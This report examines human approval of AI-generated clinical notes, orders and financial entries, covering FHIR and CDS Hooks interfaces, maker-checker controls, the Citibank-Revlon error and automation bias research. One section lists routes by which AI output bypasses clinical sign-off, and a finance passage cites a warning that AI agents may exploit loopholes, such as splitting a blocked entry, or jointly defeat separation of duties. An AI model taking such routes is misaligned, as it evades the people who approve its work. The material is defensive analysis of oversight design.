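According to Oracle's *Create a document reference*, a program that uses Oracle Health's interface for outside programs to write a note with a clinician's access can give the note only the status "final". In January 2026, a developer asked on Oracle's forum how to create preliminary documents for clinicians to sign in PowerChart, Oracle's charting program (Brown, 2026, *DocumentReference Preliminary Status*). Halaxy's interface accepts both "preliminary" for a draft and "final" for a published note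 (*Create DocumentReference*).

With an interface like Halaxy's, the draft can wait in the chart until the clinician signs it there. A scribe that uses Oracle's interface has to hold the draft elsewhere and send it after approval. The record system then receives a finished note and relies on the scribe's software to ensure that a clinician approved it. If that software has a fault, the chart's own signing screen can't catch it, because the note never passes through it.

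HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which adapts FHIR for use in the United States, also includes a review queue, but for notes from patients. A patient's note can wait on the server until someone reviews it, while a note that a clinician's program writes directly goes into the record immediately. In the ballot version of the guide, directly written notes must also be available to ordinary searches as soon as the server accepts them. A hospital could treat AI notes like patient notes, although this guidance is informative, not binding.

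The doctor's signature on the note shouldn't release everything else the AI scribe made from the recording. O'Kane and colleagues list patient letters, referrals and suggested procedure codes among current outputs. If an aspirin instruction appears in both the note and a letter to the patient, deleting it from the note leaves the letter unchanged. The doctor needs to approve each output separately, or the software has to regenerate the letter from the signed note and show it to the doctor again.

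Products differ in how long they keep recordings and transcripts, so some may be deleted before the doctor reviews the draft. O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, but a doctor who opens the draft afterward can check it only against memory.

A tool that works from stored measurements can show reviewers the data behind its text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, built an editor that places each AI-written section beside charts of the patient's readings. The model can't approve a report or send it to a patient. In a pilot, three physicians reviewed 24 reports. They did not report saving time over writing the reports themselves, because they still felt obliged to check everything.

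### An AI-suggested order through CDS Hooks

Suggestions for orders often come from software outside the record system. HL7's *CDS Hooks* is the standard for connecting the two (CDS stands for clinical decision support). Suppose the patient with the painful ankle takes a blood thinner and the doctor starts to order ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding. An AI service could suggest paracetamol as follows:

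1. The doctor selects ibuprofen. This is a *hook*, a point in the doctor's work at which the record system calls outside services. The system sends the service the draft order and the identities of the doctor and patient.
2. The service looks up the patient's other medicines, either in data that came with the request or through temporary access to the chart. HL7 recommends an answer within about half a second.
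3. The service returns a *card* with a one-sentence summary, a level of urgency and a suggestion. The suggestion contains two actions, which delete the ibuprofen order and create one for paracetamol.
4. The doctor accepts the suggestion, dismisses the card or ignores it.
5. If the doctor accepts, the record system carries out both actions. In a typical ordering screen, the paracetamol order is still unsigned at this point, so the doctor has another chance to check it.

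The doctor can't accept only part of a suggestion, so if the service had added a blood test as another action, the same click would have ordered it too. The service can also mark a suggestion as recommended, and the record system may preselect it, in which case a doctor who presses "Continue" approves the suggestion without having chosen it.

The record system can report the doctor's response to the service, but it doesn't report ignored cards. If a service returns 1,000 cards and receives 80 acceptances and 20 dismissals, its developer could advertise an acceptance rate of 80%, although doctors accepted only 8% of the cards. The developer can't tell whether doctors ignored the other 900 or never saw them, because the record system may choose not to display a card.

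### Actions without a click

The current CDS Hooks specification, version 2.0.1, also lets a service change the chart without any click. The service's response can include *system actions*, which don't appear on a card and which the record system may apply automatically. Like the actions in a suggestion, they can create, update or delete a resource, and the specification doesn't limit them to administrative data. The hospital and its vendor control whether the record system applies them and whether a person has to approve them first.

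In a proposal recorded by HL7 for a guide on insurance coverage, system actions are the preferred way to attach coverage information to an order. This use is fairly harmless, and few hospitals would want a doctor to approve each update. But the same mechanism could change a dose if the record system accepted every system action from a service it trusts. HL7 received a change request to clarify that system actions are for changes that skip review and suggestions are for changes that need it. The request was still unresolved in 2024.

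System actions are likely to stay. Version 2.0 introduced them, according to the change log in HL7's *CDS Hooks*, and the draft of version 3.0 in HL7's *CDSHooksResponse* keeps them. HL7's *Validation Results for CDSHooks* (2026), dated 24 November, contains a request to publish version 3.0.0, mostly as a stable standard with some parts still on trial. A hospital that promises human approval of every AI-suggested order needs a setting that rejects system actions from AI services, or at least restricts them to a short list of administrative fields.

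### Limiting what an AI service can write

Outside programs get access to FHIR data through *scopes*, permissions written as short codes. The scope `user/Observation.read` lets a program read test results and other observations that the current user is allowed to see. The scope `system/DocumentReference.write` lets a program write notes under its own authority, with no user present.

In CDS Hooks, each access token works only for one service and one user, and HL7 recommends that the record system cancel it once the service has answered. HL7's example token lasts five minutes and permits only reading. An AI service that returns suggestions needs no write access, since the record system makes the changes. The guarded-commit design also relies on keeping the model separate from the write credential.

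But a read-only token doesn't prevent system actions. The service describes the change, and the record system applies it with its own, broader permissions. To find out whether the service can alter the chart, an auditor has to check both the service's scopes and the system actions that the record system accepts.

A write scope such as `system/DocumentReference.write` specifies a resource type and an operation, but doesn't distinguish a draft from a final note. If a scribe's account should create only drafts, the server needs an extra rule that rejects any other status from that account. Oracle's interface doesn't accept drafts, so an account under that rule couldn't write anything through it. There, the hospital has to give the write scope to a separate component that runs after approval, and not to the component that runs the model.

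### Labels for AI-generated data

HL7 is developing a common way to mark data that AI has produced or changed. According to *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025), a blog post that announced the work, the aim is to let people and software judge whether such data are reliable or need further review. The resulting guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, has two levels.

The basic level is a label with the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". It goes in the metadata at the top of a resource, where any program can find it without a second search. The guide requires the label on every resource that AI has influenced, even if AI supplied only one diagnosis code. Developers can also label that one code to distinguish it from the parts a clinician wrote.

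The label does not show whether a clinician reviewed the content. An unread draft and a note that a doctor corrected line by line carry the same label. If a clinic uses AI scribes for nearly all visits, nearly all of its notes will carry the label, and it will no longer help a reader decide which ones to check.

The more detailed level is a provenance record, which can identify the model, the prompt, the chart data the model received and the people involved. HL7's full example lists an AI system as the author of a test result and a care plan, and a person as the verifier. An approval gate needs to record this information, but the guide makes provenance optional, so a clinician may still have used AI to write an entry that has no provenance record. A hospital can require provenance in its own policy, and should also store the hash of the approved text, as a guarded commit does.

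*AI Transparency on FHIR* is not yet a finished standard. HL7 balloted a first version in January 2026. According to the guide's list of changes, HL7 has since made the label mandatory and added a way to record how certain the AI's inference was. HL7 still described the 22 November 2026 copy as a working build, not an authorised publication. Vendors that adopt the guide now may have to change their software later.

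### Routes around the clinical gate

AI output can reach a chart, or the people who use the chart, by routes that don't pass through the approval step as its designers intended. Some of these routes are documented in use or are part of published interfaces. Others are technically possible, but whether a hospital has them depends on its products and settings.

| Route | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
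| Copy and paste | A clinician moves text from an outside tool into a note | Documented in use |
| System actions | The record system applies an AI service's change without a click | Documented in the CDS Hooks specification |
| Broad service accounts | A program files a note as final under its own authority | Documented as an option in Oracle's interface; use to avoid approval is possible |
| Visible drafts | Other staff or programs read a note before the doctor signs it | Draft storage is documented; who can see the drafts depends on the system |
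| Early extraction | Software saves codes or medicines from an unsigned note | Possible |
| Automatic signing | A timer changes a draft to final after a deadline | Possible |

Copying and pasting is the most ordinary of these. Most AI scribes in the comparison that O'Kane and colleagues cite required it. The doctor must still approve the note by signing it, but the pasted text has no provenance or AI label unless someone adds them. HL7's labelling guide can't be used to recover this information later, because detecting AI-written text is outside its scope.

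Service accounts are more dangerous because they can remove the doctor from the process. Oracle lets programs with system-level access write notes as "final" or "amended". Developers do receive this kind of access. The app in the forum post *422 Unprocessable Entity while creating DocumentReference* held the scope `system/DocumentReference.write`, although Oracle's server rejected its note as invalid. A programming mistake would be enough for an AI scribe with the same scope to file a correctly formatted note that no doctor had approved, though the post is not evidence that anyone has used such access to file unapproved AI text.

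Drafts can spread because FHIR has two status fields for a note. One describes the entry that points to the document, and the other describes the document itself. In Halaxy's interface, the first is "current" by default, even when the second is "preliminary". A program that requests all current notes could therefore retrieve unsigned drafts along with signed notes. If it then writes a summary for a nurse, an aspirin instruction in a draft could reach the nurse before the doctor can delete it. Programs that use notes as evidence should check the document's own status, and servers should hide drafts from accounts that don't need them.

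If software extracts data from a note before the doctor signs it, the chart could end up contradicting itself. Medicines and notes are separate resources, so software could add aspirin to the medication list while the note is still a draft. If the doctor then deletes the aspirin line and signs, the note passes every check, but the medication list still contains aspirin. Engineers can test for this by creating a draft note for an invented patient, leaving it unsigned, and looking for new medicines, diagnoses or billing codes elsewhere in the chart.

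A record system could also sign notes automatically if the doctor does nothing for, say, 72 hours, even if the doctor is away. These notes would have the same "final" status as notes a doctor had read, unless the system stores why the status changed. Many signatures exactly 72 hours after the drafts appeared, or at times when the doctor wasn't logged in, would reveal the timer.

### How a signed error spreads

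Once a doctor has signed a note, other people and programs can reasonably rely on it. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that researchers should keep following AI-written notes after they are signed, because the text may be copied into later notes and used in orders, billing codes, disease registries and other AI tools. Their article is a commentary and doesn't measure how often this happens. The basic problem is older than AI, since clinicians have long copied passages between electronic notes.

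How an error carries into later care depends on the kind of error. In one of Sorin and Klang's examples, a scribe leaves out a patient's shortness of breath, and the next clinician doesn't know that anyone discussed it. A wrong dose is easier to notice but can end up in the next medication list. If the scribe omits the reason for a plan, a later clinician may continue the plan without knowing whether the reason still applies.

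Suppose the doctor misses the aspirin line and signs the note on Monday. On Tuesday, the software puts aspirin into a referral letter. On Wednesday, a colleague copies Monday's plan into a new note, and on Thursday an AI tool summarises the chart and lists aspirin among the patient's medicines. The tool found aspirin in three documents, all of which depend on one sentence that the scribe invented. The repetition looks like strong confirmation, and anyone who reads the summary sees aspirin as an established part of the patient's history.

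On Friday, the doctor discovers the mistake and amends Monday's note. FHIR stores the correction as a new version of that note, with the status "amended". The referral letter, Wednesday's note and the summary are separate documents, and their statuses remain "final". Copied text normally carries no link to its source, so the record system cannot trace the correction to the copies. A program could regenerate the summary, but the new summary may list aspirin again if the program still reads Wednesday's note.

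Coded data need separate corrections for the same reason. A billing code or registry entry doesn't contain the sentence that led to it, so a search for the word "aspirin" won't necessarily find it. If Monday's error had been a false diagnosis, the doctor could have removed it from the note, but its code could still affect quality statistics and the advice of other decision-support tools.

Provenance records could help the hospital trace some of these copies. If the AI summary's provenance lists Monday's note as a source, the hospital can search for everything that used the note and send each item back for review. This works only for software that records its sources, and a clinician's copy and paste usually leaves no such record. The referral letter may already be in another hospital's system. The doctor's amendment doesn't change that copy, so someone has to send a correction, and a person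 at the other hospital has to act on it.

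## Two-person approval in financial systems

An accountant often needs a colleague's approval to make an entry official, whereas a doctor usually signs a clinic note alone. This maker-checker rule, which predates AI, stops a dishonest employee from moving money alone and gives a second person the chance to notice an honest mistake. It is one form of *separation of duties*, which Clark and Wilson also built into their model. *Segregation of duties and access security*, part of the documentation for Sage Intacct's accounting software, describes the aim as ensuring that no one can bypass financial controls or is responsible for an entire process.

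### How accounting software separates maker and checker

Suppose Maria, an accountant, wants to record $40,000 of consulting work that her company received in March but hasn't been billed for. This entry, called an accrual, records the cost in the month the work was done. Maria's role in the software lets her create entries but not post them to the general ledger, while her manager Tom's role lets him post them. Companies also keep lists of permissions that no one person may hold together, such as adding a new supplier and paying it.

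Tom can approve entries up to $50,000, and larger ones go to the finance director. A limit on single entries is easy to evade by splitting $120,000 into three entries of $40,000, so the software should also add up related entries. AI makes this check more important. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that AI agents may exploit loopholes to finish their tasks efficiently, and splitting a blocked entry would be an obvious one.

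Until Tom approves it, Maria's entry is *parked*, a term from SAP's accounting software. The software saves a parked entry as a draft that Maria can still change or delete, and doesn't add it to the account balances. Once Tom posts it, the balances change, and the only way to correct a mistake is with another entry.

The software also has to stop Maria from approving her own entry, which it does by comparing the approver's user ID with the creator's. Alhuda's *Maker-checker (segregation of duties)*, the documentation of a small accounting project, extends the ban to rejecting and reversing one's own entries. Otherwise, Maria could change balances on her own by reversing an entry that she and Tom had agreed on.

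### Who made an entry that an AI prepared

In April, Maria starts an AI agent to prepare the accruals. Uniqus' *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026) describes such an agent, which reads service agreements, purchase orders, delivery data and earlier entries, works out what the company owes, proposes the accruals and drafts the supporting documents. The agent parks each entry under its own user ID. Maria opens an entry and presses "Approve". The software confirms that her ID differs from the agent's and posts the entry.

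The entry has passed the maker-checker test, but only one person has seen it. If Maria were dishonest, she could tell the agent to accrue a cost for a friend's company and then approve the result. An honest mistake could also get through. If she gave the agent the wrong month's purchase orders, she would probably check its work against the same wrong orders.

Maria should therefore count as a maker along with the agent, and someone else should approve the entry. She should still review it first, because she may know the supplier and the contract better than Tom does, but her review does not count as the independent one.

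The same reasoning applies to anyone who can shape the agent's output. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends separating the power to configure an AI from the power to approve its output. COSO is an American body, sponsored by five accounting and finance associations, whose framework companies widely use for financial controls. An employee who can edit the agent's prompt can change hundreds of entries without opening any of them. A self-approval check for AI-prepared entries could look like this:

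```
makers = {run.started_by, agent.configured_by, entry.edited_by}

require approver is a person
require approver not in makers
```

The `edited_by` field covers the case where an approver changes an entry before approving it. If Tom corrects the amount from $40,000 to $45,000, he has written part of the entry, so a third person should check the new figure.

To stop people from approving the work of agents they started, the software must be able to identify who started each agent. KPMG asks companies whether their agents have their own user IDs or run under a shared service account, which weakens the audit trail. If five accountants start agents through one account, the software can't identify which of them to exclude as a checker.

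A timer starts scheduled runs, so they have no human maker to exclude from approval. CPA Practice Advisor's *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close* recommends that one named person own each agent's output. In INTHEBLACK, the magazine of the professional body CPA Australia, an interviewee named Lee proposes giving each agent a human sponsor, a financial limit and an expiry date. Because the owner or sponsor answers for the agent's work, it makes sense to treat that person as the maker for scheduled runs.

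Several agents acting together can also defeat separation of duties. One agent might add suppliers, another might enter invoices and a third might approve payments, each with permissions that look harmless on their own. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* recommends judging the combined actions of agents across the whole transaction. KPMG adds that agents built on the same model share its flaws, so checks made under three different user IDs may not be independent.

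These documents are advice, and companies may be slow to follow it. In a KPMG survey cited by CPA Practice Advisor, only 42% of leaders described their organisations as fully "assurance ready".

### Three workflows

AI can prepare drafts for many official acts in finance. The table compares typical versions of three, though titles and screens differ between firms.

| | Ledger entry | Credit decision | Suspicious-activity report |
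|---|---|---|---|
| AI's draft | A proposed accrual with supporting documents | A proposed approval or refusal with reasons | An account of unusual transactions, written from alerts |
| Official act | Posting to the general ledger | Recording the decision and notifying the applicant | Filing the report with the authorities |
| Approver | An accountant with posting authority | A loan officer or underwriter with authority for that amount | A compliance officer, often after an investigator's review |
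| What the approver sees | The amount, the accounts, the month and links to contracts or invoices | The application, the credit report, the model's score and the proposed reasons | The AI's account, the transactions it selected and the customer's profile |

COSO distinguishes two ways of approving ledger entries that can look identical in the software. In the first, an AI matches entries to their supporting documents, and a manager approves the postings using only the AI's output. In the second, a person repeats the match for some or all of the entries and documents the result. COSO calls the first approach reliance on the AI, which requires stronger evidence, including a record of the prompt, configuration and model version. BDO's *Reviewing AI in Finance Processes* adds that the reviewer needs suitable knowledge, since someone who doesn't understand accruals could repeat the match correctly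 and still miss that the cost belongs in another month.

Some entries have no individual approver. In COSO's example, an AI agent posts matched items automatically if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. A person reviews everything else. Because people approve the threshold instead of each automatic entry, COSO requires several people to approve any change to it and staff to sample the results afterward. Lowering the threshold from 98% to 90% could release thousands of entries at once without individual approval.

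An approval gate also can't catch a missing entry. In another of COSO's examples, a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills and the AI stopped recording the monthly accrual, so neither a maker nor a checker had anything to review. Staff found the gap only when they compared the month's figures with what they expected, which delayed closing the accounts.

The approver of a credit decision has to judge both the outcome and the stated reasons. An officer might rightly refuse a loan because the applicant's income is too low, but approve a draft notice that misleads the applicant by citing a debt they have already repaid. Lenders often reserve a second reviewer for large loans and exceptions to policy, because two people's time can cost more than a small loan earns. They may leave small decisions to software alone where the law allows automated credit decisions.

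Suspicious-activity reports begin with monitoring software. Suppose a customer makes four cash deposits of $9,500 in a week, each just below the $10,000 US threshold for reporting cash transactions. The software raises an alert, and an AI collects the customer's transactions and drafts a summary of them. An investigator edits the draft, and a compliance officer decides whether to file it with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office. The bank generally has 30 days to file after detecting the suspicious facts.

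The AI's selection of transactions matters more here than its wording. If it leaves out a salary payment that explains the money, or a transfer abroad that makes the deposits look more suspicious, the investigator and the compliance officer may both decide from incomplete information. An applicant who is refused can dispute the decision, but a customer who is reported will not point out the mistake, because US law forbids the bank to tell customers that it has reported them.

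### How much a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer adds another factor to the formula for escaped errors:

escaped errors = p(1 − d1)(1 − d2)

Here p is the draft error rate, and d1 and d2 are the two reviewers' catch rates. If 50 of 1,000 drafts are again wrong and the first reviewer, Maria, catches 60% of them, 20 errors remain. If Tom, the second reviewer, catches half of those, the other 10 enter the ledger, an error rate of 1% of all drafts.

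The formula assumes that Tom is as good at finding the errors Maria missed as he is at finding errors in general. This is false if he trusts her to be careful, because he may check only the total and catch just 10% of what she missed. Maria may also become less careful because she knows that Tom will look. In the extreme, Tom signs without reading, as employees did with some US foreclosure affidavits.

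A shared AI summary causes a different problem. Suppose Maria and Tom both read the AI's explanation of each entry instead of the contract, and the explanation leaves out the facts that would reveal 20 of the 50 errors. Neither of them can catch those 20, however carefully they read. If h is the share of errors that the summary hides, the formula becomes:

escaped errors = p[h + (1 − h)(1 − d1)(1 − d2)]

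The table gives results for the same 1,000 drafts. The catch rates are invented.

| Situation | Caught by Maria | Caught by Tom | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria reviews alone and catches 60% | 30 | – | 20 |
| Tom reviews independently and catches half the rest | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Tom relies on Maria and catches 10% of the rest | 30 | 2 | 18 |
| Tom relies on Maria, and she catches only 40% | 20 | 3 | 27 |
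| Both use a summary that hides 20 errors | 18 | 6 | 26 |

In the last two situations, two reviewers let through more errors than Maria did alone when she read the contracts carefully. If the reviewers share a summary, adding more of them would help little, because at least 20 errors would always remain. Giving Tom the contract instead of the summary could help much more.

Even reviewers who never talk to each other tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to spot. Suppose half of the 50 errors are easy and half are hard, and Maria and Tom each catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each catches 50% overall, so the first formula predicts 12 or 13 escaped errors. The actual number is 20 or 21, nearly all of them hard. A company that measures its reviewers separately and multiplies the results will therefore tend to overestimate how many errors the pair catches.

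Automated checks can share errors too. An earlier version of the financial data system that Bhatnagar and Marla tested labelled calculations as independently verified after repeating the same computation, so a bug would have produced the same wrong answer twice. They replaced this check with separately written code that uses different methods, and its results matched all 15,000 numeric records. They acknowledge that the two programs still share mathematical assumptions, so both could apply the same wrong formula.

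No study has measured d1 and d2 for pairs of people who check AI drafts in a bank. However, Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reported that bank leaders were starting to worry about workers missing the mistakes of AI models that are usually right.

### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

The best-documented failure of multi-person approval in a bank happened at Citibank in August 2020 and didn't involve AI. Citibank was the agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share in a new one, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest due so far. Citibank was not supposed to send them any principal.

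The facts come from the Second Circuit's 2022 appeal ruling in *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP*, which largely repeats the trial judge's findings. The easiest way to process the exchange in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan. Staff would then direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" and pay out only the interest.

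Citibank had a "six-eye" rule that required three people to review such a transaction. The maker, who worked for a contractor in India, entered the payment. The checker, a manager at the same contractor, verified it. The approver, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, made the final check.

Flexcube sent money out of the bank unless the user suppressed the payment. According to the trial judge's findings, the instructions required staff to enter the wash account in three fields to do this. The maker entered it in one, and all three men believed that this was enough. A warning then appeared on the screen to say that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the warning seemed to describe the intended payment. (Warnings also failed to prevent Citigroup's 2022 trading error.)

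The next day, Citibank discovered that it had sent the lenders the full principal, three years before it was due. Some of them refused to return about $500 million. The trial court let them keep it in 2021, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022. By December, Citibank had settled with all ten remaining lenders, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

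The checker and the approver compared the screen with the same incorrect rule that the maker had followed, so each had almost no chance of catching this mistake, however carefully they examined the fields. If each would normally catch 90% of wrong payments, the two-reviewer formula gives a miss rate of one in 100, which is far too low for a mistake like this one. A fourth person with the same training would probably have approved the payment too.

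A check that didn't depend on knowing how Flexcube worked would have helped. Revlon had sent Citibank only the money for the interest, so a program that compared the outgoing total with the amount received would have found a difference of hundreds of millions of dollars.

The case shows that three approvals can fail together, but not how often they do, because payments that a checker stops don't end up in court. An AI could easily create the same kind of shared mistake. If its summary of a payment wrongly stated that the principal was going to the wash account, every approver who read it would start from that false belief.

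### Gates on only one side of a decision

Some systems let software reject applications but require a person to approve them. *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) describes one at Sapphire Capital Partners, a British fund manager that invests in young companies. An AI model reads a company's pitch and rates it in six categories, using evidence from the web and the company register. Separate code combines the ratings into a score out of 100. If the score falls below a threshold that the fund sets, the software can reject the application automatically. Approval requires a person's decision at a final investment-committee stage, which users can't remove from the process.

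Two-person approval protects the fund from investing in a bad company because of an AI's mistake. A mistaken rejection mostly harms the founders, who lose a possible investor without anyone reading their pitch. The fund also misses a good investment, but it never finds out. Tang and Carson couldn't measure these errors because their data covered 243 companies the fund had backed, and no one knows how the rejected companies would have done as its investments.

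The results suggest that a threshold would reject some good companies. Among 142 investments at least three years old, those that had more than doubled in value scored 77.2 on average, compared with 62.7 for those the fund had written off. But a quarter of the successful ones scored below 73, so a threshold of 73 would have excluded them. The scores may also look more accurate than they were, because the AI could search the web for news published after the fund had invested, and successful companies get more coverage.

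The scoring rules also push in one direction, toward lower ratings. If the model finds no outside evidence for a factual category, such as a company's sales or market, the code caps the rating at 60, 70 or 78, depending on the company's stage. A second call to the same model then looks for contradictions and can lower ratings but not raise them. It lowered the scores of 135 of the 142 companies, and the average reduction across all 142 was about three points. These rules counter founders' exaggerations, but they can't correct a rating that starts too low.

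The system sometimes misses evidence that exists. In a separate trial with 20 new applications, reviewers checked 32 category ratings that the system had marked as lacking outside support and found that 7 could have been supported. Tang and Carson say the fund sends companies with little public evidence to an analyst, but they warn that the automatic threshold could still exclude those companies' founders without a human reading their pitch.

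In the same trial, analysts reviewing the 20 AI reports corrected 14 of them, making 29 corrections in all. Applications took them an average of 44.7 minutes without the AI and 18.9 minutes with it, and they spent half of that shorter time checking sources and fixing errors. Analysts make no such corrections when the software rejects an application automatically.

The system also makes disagreement more work than agreement. A user who overrides its recommendation, such as a committee member who wants to back a company against its advice, has to write a justification, while a user who accepts the recommendation doesn't. The software stores the justification with the user's name and the time, which gives auditors a useful record. Requiring a short reason for either decision would remove the difference.

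Tang and Carson recommend that users of such systems review a sample of the automatic rejections. Suppose a fund rejects 1,000 applications automatically, and an analyst reads a random 100 of them and finds four that deserved a meeting. The best estimate is that the software wrongly turned away 40 companies, although a sample this small is consistent with anything from about 10 to 100. The review measures how often the analyst disagrees with the software, not whether the companies would have succeeded, but it gives the fund some idea of errors it would otherwise never see.

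Lenders also have to choose which automated decisions a person must confirm. If software approves small loans by itself and a person must confirm each refusal, the unreviewed errors mostly hurt the lender, through unpaid debt, and borrowers who take on more than they can afford. If software refuses loans by itself and a person must confirm each approval, the unreviewed errors mostly hurt applicants who are wrongly refused. An organisation that considers only its own losses will tend to have a person confirm approvals.

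In anti-money-laundering work, too, approval is often required for only one of the two outcomes. A compliance officer approves each suspicious activity report, while a single investigator, or software, may close an alert that looks harmless. If closing the alert was a mistake, much of the harm falls on the victims of the crime. In October 2025, US regulators told banks that they don't have to document a decision not to file a report, so a bank that wants to review a sample of its closed alerts has to keep those records voluntarily.

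### Recording an estimate before seeing the AI's

One way to make a reviewer less dependent on the AI is to ask for the reviewer's own answer first. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose this for important accounting judgements, such as how much a bank should set aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. Their protocol has four stages:

1. The accountant records an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100%. The screen hides the AI's output until this is complete.
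2. The AI's proposed answer appears, with a source for each claim and a list of missing information and unsettled assumptions.
3. The accountant rates their agreement with the AI, notes any evidence that only one of them used, and explains where their reasoning differs.
4. The accountant signs a final conclusion, which the software stores with everything from the earlier stages.

The first stage records the reviewer's initial decision, which most approval gates don't collect. If an accountant estimates losses of $2 million, the AI proposes $3 million and the accountant settles on $3 million, an auditor can see that the AI changed the result. Once the true losses are known, the company can check whether such changes tend to improve the estimates.

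Nobody has tested the protocol on accountants. Huang and colleagues checked that their software rejects steps taken in the wrong order, and had two people classify 20 invented cases using their scheme for dividing work between accountants and AI. Neither exercise could show whether the protocol improves accountants' judgements. Huang and colleagues also outline a future study comparing four ways of working, but every participant would record an estimate before seeing any AI output. The study couldn't isolate the effect of recording an estimate first without another group who see the AI's answer first.

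The first stage could also do harm. An accountant who has committed to $2 million may defend that figure against better evidence from the AI. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which auditors were reluctant to accept advice from an AI, so too little trust is a risk as well as too much. Accountants could also treat the stage as a formality, for instance by entering last year's figure as their estimate. The extra time may be acceptable for one large loan-loss estimate but not for 300 routine accruals.

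The protocol covers one accountant and one AI. With two reviewers, the software would also have to hide the first reviewer's estimate until the second had recorded their own. Otherwise, the second could just agree with the first.

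## Why reviewers accept wrong AI output

Automation bias can cause reviewers to make two kinds of error. An *error of commission* means following wrong output, such as signing a note with an aspirin instruction that nobody gave. An *error of omission* means missing something because the output didn't include it, such as signing a note that leaves out the patient's shortness of breath. A remedy that reduces errors of commission may not reduce errors of omission.

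### Experiments with students and pilots

Both terms come from aviation research in the 1990s, when computers were taking over more cockpit work. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, described an experiment in which 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. They had to keep the aircraft on target with a joystick, press a button at each waypoint on a map and respond when a gauge moved into the red. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

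The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed only 0.18. The aid also recommended the wrong response six times, and students followed an average of 3.92 of those recommendations, although the gauges or map contradicted them. Students with the aid still did better over all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84, so an organisation that looked only at the overall average would have missed these new errors.

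On average, students thought the aid announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so excessive faith in it can't be the whole explanation. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for monitoring, or who believed it made their responses more accurate, made more errors of both kinds.

A second experiment, with 144 students, tested three remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation, and some learned about automation bias beforehand. Neither the second person nor the prompt made a significant difference. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in an article on two-person crews that the training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A trained student can check a recommendation when it appears, but nothing on the screen prompts a check for an event the aid has missed. The result for pairs casts doubt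 on the maker-checker rule. However, the second student also had multiplication problems to solve, and a checker with time set aside might do better.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots through similar tests in a flight simulator. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. A reviewer's sincere statement that they checked a draft is therefore weak evidence that they did.

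In a 2010 review, psychologist Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that people monitor a machine less when other tasks compete for their attention, and that this happens to experts as well as beginners. A doctor who signs notes between patients works under these conditions.

### Wrong suggestions about medical images

Doctors worked with fallible computer advice long before language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drug treatment in 10%.

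In the best-known experiment with medical images, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this experiment among others and gives the share of correct ratings by radiologists' experience.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
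|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists never read the images unaided, so part of each gap in accuracy may come from right suggestions helping them rather than wrong ones misleading them.

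A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), had nine readers look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. When the AI marked a false aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 23.3% of scans unremarkable, down from 63.3% when they read the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias, especially given the mammography results.

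Reviewers can also describe a case correctly and still approve the wrong action. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists categorised breast images and recommended what to do next. When they categorised a case correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed their recommendation to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. They chose the wrong category but the right recommendation in only 4.3% of evaluations. A gate that asks reviewers to confirm only the findings would miss a wrong recommendation, so it should ask about the proposed action separately.

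### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In these studies, the AI was wrong about particular cases. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), Nadine Schlicker and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice an AI that was getting steadily worse, and whether judging each case first would protect them. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students. Another 39.6% were residents, and 22.9% were more experienced doctors.

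Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendations. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited the recommendations by hand so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third and none of the last. For the last ten, the on-screen image of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

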